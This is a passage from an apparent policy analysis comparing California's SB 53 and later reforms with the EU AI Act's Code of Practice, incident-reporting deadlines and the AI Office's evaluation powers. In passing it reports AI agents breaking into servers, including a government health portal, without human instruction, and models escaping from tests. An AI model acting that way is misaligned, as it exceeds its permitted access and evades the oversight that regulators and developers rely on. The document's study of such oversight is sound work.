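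The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer. It responds to the evidence dilemma by proposing that the state first pass a law that produces evidence, then use that evidence to write better laws. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, would design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check their claims. On this view SB 53 is a "critical first step". Several of the contributors have a stake in the matter, and the Carnegie report is partly a defence of their own design. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, has since joined Anthropic. One member of the writing group now works at Cal OES and one adviser at OpenAI.

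The argument works fairly well for the published frameworks. Developers write them, which is an obvious weakness, but anyone can compare them with what the company does, and the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The argument works much less well for incidents. Catastrophes are rare, and by the time anyone can learn from one, the harm is done. A law meant to gather evidence about them should therefore cover near misses, and SB 53's definition of an incident leaves most of those out. Ziosi and her co-writers themselves say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, so the two sides disagree less about this than they might seem to.

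GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, proposes that governments require reports of near misses and independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and that governments test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A wider definition of a reportable incident would bring in many more reports, some of them trivial, and Cal OES would need staff able to sort them. The extra work seems worthwhile, since OpenAI's 80-odd incidents are a manageable number.

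SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require a review of "critical safety incident", the definition that failed. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. This is difficult because California keeps no register of developers, and often only the company knows how much compute it used for training.

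The narrow definition also weakens whistleblower protection. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI had known about the unpublished incidents. If those incidents were not critical safety incidents, the company had no duty to report them, and the researcher could not cite its silence as a violation. To be protected, the researcher would have to show reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. An engineer outside the safety teams would not have SB 53's special protection, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

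### Repairs to the law

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, California Governor Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency to study four changes to its AI safety laws. One would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones. The others would place independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories, have such organisations check the developers' frameworks and reports, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models.

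Newsom had signed two laws earlier that month that set up part of a system for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for its work on auditors. The order treats compulsory verification as a possible amendment, so developers apparently do not yet have to give any of these organisations access.

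The agency published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations call for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its successors. Independent testing would do most to close the information gap, because the state would no longer have to rely on developers' accounts of their own models.

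New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. All three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days, but Fischer and Presta note that their definition of an incident is essentially the same as California's, so the shorter deadline would apply to the same small set of events.

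California's recommendations still need legislation. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, and that Newsom planned another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. A special session would let the new laws take effect immediately, but the decision to call one will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

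## The EU Code of Practice and the powers of the AI Office

The European Union already has much of what California's lawmakers are drafting, including the power to test a model and to order its withdrawal from the market. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

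The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but many of them are vague. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days (SpringLex, 2024). The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies such details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

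Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding under the AI Act. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this by other means. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic has also signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

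According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, companies that sign the Code can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but is not bound by the Code's fixed deadlines. If a non-signatory such as Meta reported an incident after three weeks, the AI Office would have to argue that this was an undue delay.

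### Who receives what

| Recipient | Information | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report, where managing systemic risk requires them | Training summary by release |
| Companies building on the model | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it | By release, with answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
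| The AI Office, on request | Technical documentation, including training compute, energy use and detailed test results | When it asks |
| The AI Office, unasked | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold; the safety framework; the model report; serious incident reports | At fixed points before, at and after release |

Providers can record most of the basic facts in the Code's Model Documentation Form, which marks the intended recipient of each item. Training compute and energy use, for example, are for the authorities only, and the AI Office has to ask for them.

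The documents that signatories must send without being asked are more revealing. The safety chapter (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework must define tiers of risk and estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. California's law requires a similar framework, but developers can redact the published version.

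In the model report, the company explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It also describes how it uses the model to develop other models, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any.

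Signatories must include all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These examples let officials see whether a model that scored badly on a hacking test lacked the skill or refused to try. But if a model misbehaved in 8% of runs, as agents did in the UK's July tests, five random samples would include a case only about a third of the time (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company still draws them.

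The report is due by the day of release, so officials may have no time to study it before the public gets the model. A company acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it promptly sends an interim version with its main justification. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A model that the company never releases may not need its own report.

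### What the public learns about training data

Every provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Commission's July 2025 template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of each type of data in broad ranges. For text, the top range is above 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second part lists the sources. Providers must name the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10% of domains by volume of content. They must also say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. The third part covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

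To protect trade secrets, the template lets providers omit individual works, the exact mix of data, and the names of rightsholders who licensed material to them. A large newspaper could probably use the summary to find out whether a company had scraped its website, but a novelist could not find out whether a particular book was in the data. The summary would also be little help in checking whether a company had filtered out material on biological threats, so the AI Office would have to ask for that information separately.

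There is little public evidence on how well companies have complied. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published in September on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reported that one set of the AI Office's enforcement letters was aimed especially at providers that had neither joined its voluntary talks nor published a summary. So some companies had apparently still not published one a year after the duty began. They may not all have been breaking the law, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a similar high-level summary, which must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, but it does not require a list of scraped domains.

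### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the kind of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
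| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The analysis of the cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

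A cyberattack can count even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion fits these categories much better than it fits SB 53's. Near misses do not need a separate report, but a company may have to update its model report because of them. Patterns of near misses connected to an incident belong in the incident report.

It is less clear whether any of this covers models that a company has not released. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by SpringLex, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

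Two duties in the EU AI Act would make little sense if the law ignored every model until its release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. A plausible interpretation is that the Act covers development only for models that a company means to sell, but this would leave out a model built purely for internal use.

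### A hypothetical European Medicare breach

Suppose the Medicare portal had belonged to an EU member state and everything else had happened on the same dates. The agent disrupted no critical infrastructure and, as far as anyone knows, read no personal data, so the only category that could apply is a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code does not define "serious". The data were not very sensitive, and the agent left behind only a small test file. The event would probably still qualify, because the agent broke into a government health server without any human telling it to, and the Code lists cyberattacks as an example of the category.

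OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so its first report would have been due by 17 August at the latest, and its first update by 14 September if the incident was still unresolved. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 24 days after the first deadline. Even a report on 17 August would have come 59 days after the breach. The Code requires companies to keep track of incidents but sets no deadline for searching their own records.

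OpenAI would also have had two legal arguments for not reporting at all. First, the model was unreleased, so the research exemption might apply. Second, the Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes priority over the Code's, covers the harms in the other three rows of the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. If either argument succeeded, only OpenAI's voluntary promise to follow the Code would remain, and the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code alone.

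Even a report filed on time might not have reached the people running the portal. It would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the Act. The Code does not list the victim as a recipient, so the health agency would have depended on the AI Office, a national authority or OpenAI to pass on the warning.

### Checking the developer's account

Unlike California's Cal OES, the AI Office can demand documents and answers from providers, fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

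The detailed rules for evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they let the Commission request source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. Its evaluators can have at least as much access as the provider's employees. They can also have the provider switch off logging of their activity if the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. Without those logs, it is harder for the provider to learn which tests the evaluators run and train a model to pass them.

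Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

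Officials still need to know where to look. The AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office, and a third of them can together propose that it request information from a provider. The Office may refuse such a proposal.

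The research exemption could limit these powers as well as the reporting duty, because the power to evaluate a "general-purpose AI model" depends on the same definition. This is a version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. The problem is smaller for OpenAI or Anthropic than for a company with no products, because both already sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can question them as providers.

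### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative. His firm represents providers, so he saw this from their side.

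OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins over the summer. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. This is some evidence that the AI Office's legal powers matter, because the companies' voluntary disclosures left out information the regulator wanted.

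Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But published accounts of enforcement so far describe requests for information, with no compulsory evaluations or fines. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far the powers extend to models that escape from tests.

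### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models by agreement with the developers. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Neither institute had the legal power to require access.

Under these arrangements, the institutes' staff examined models directly before public release, whereas the developer writes the EU's model report and provides it only at release. However, a developer can refuse a voluntary test, or offer less time or a weaker version of the model. A government that relies on developers' goodwill also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The strongest arrangement would probably combine early testing by agreement with a legal power to use if a company refuses.

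### Cost, confidentiality and staffing

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit, as the dispute over unreleased models shows. The cost of the safety chapter is easier to defend. The experts who led its drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, most of which can afford the paperwork, and smaller companies can submit less detailed reports. But the experts also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold. Without a change, the rules could burden companies whose models are far from the frontier.

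Confidentiality is a harder problem because an unredacted model report describes a company's security measures and its plans for future models, which makes the AI Office an attractive target for spies and hackers. The Act imposes a duty of confidentiality, the Code provides for secure channels, and outside experts must follow security protocols. These safeguards seem adequate for most documents, but less so for model weights, because a leak would be irreversible. It would be safer for officials to examine weights on the company's premises where possible.

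The most serious objection is that the AI Office may not have enough people to use the information it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request the following month. The drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They thought recruitment mattered as much as numbers, and pointed to the UK institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates, hires quickly and has drawn experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Commission is recruiting (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), but it has to compete with the companies it regulates for the same people.
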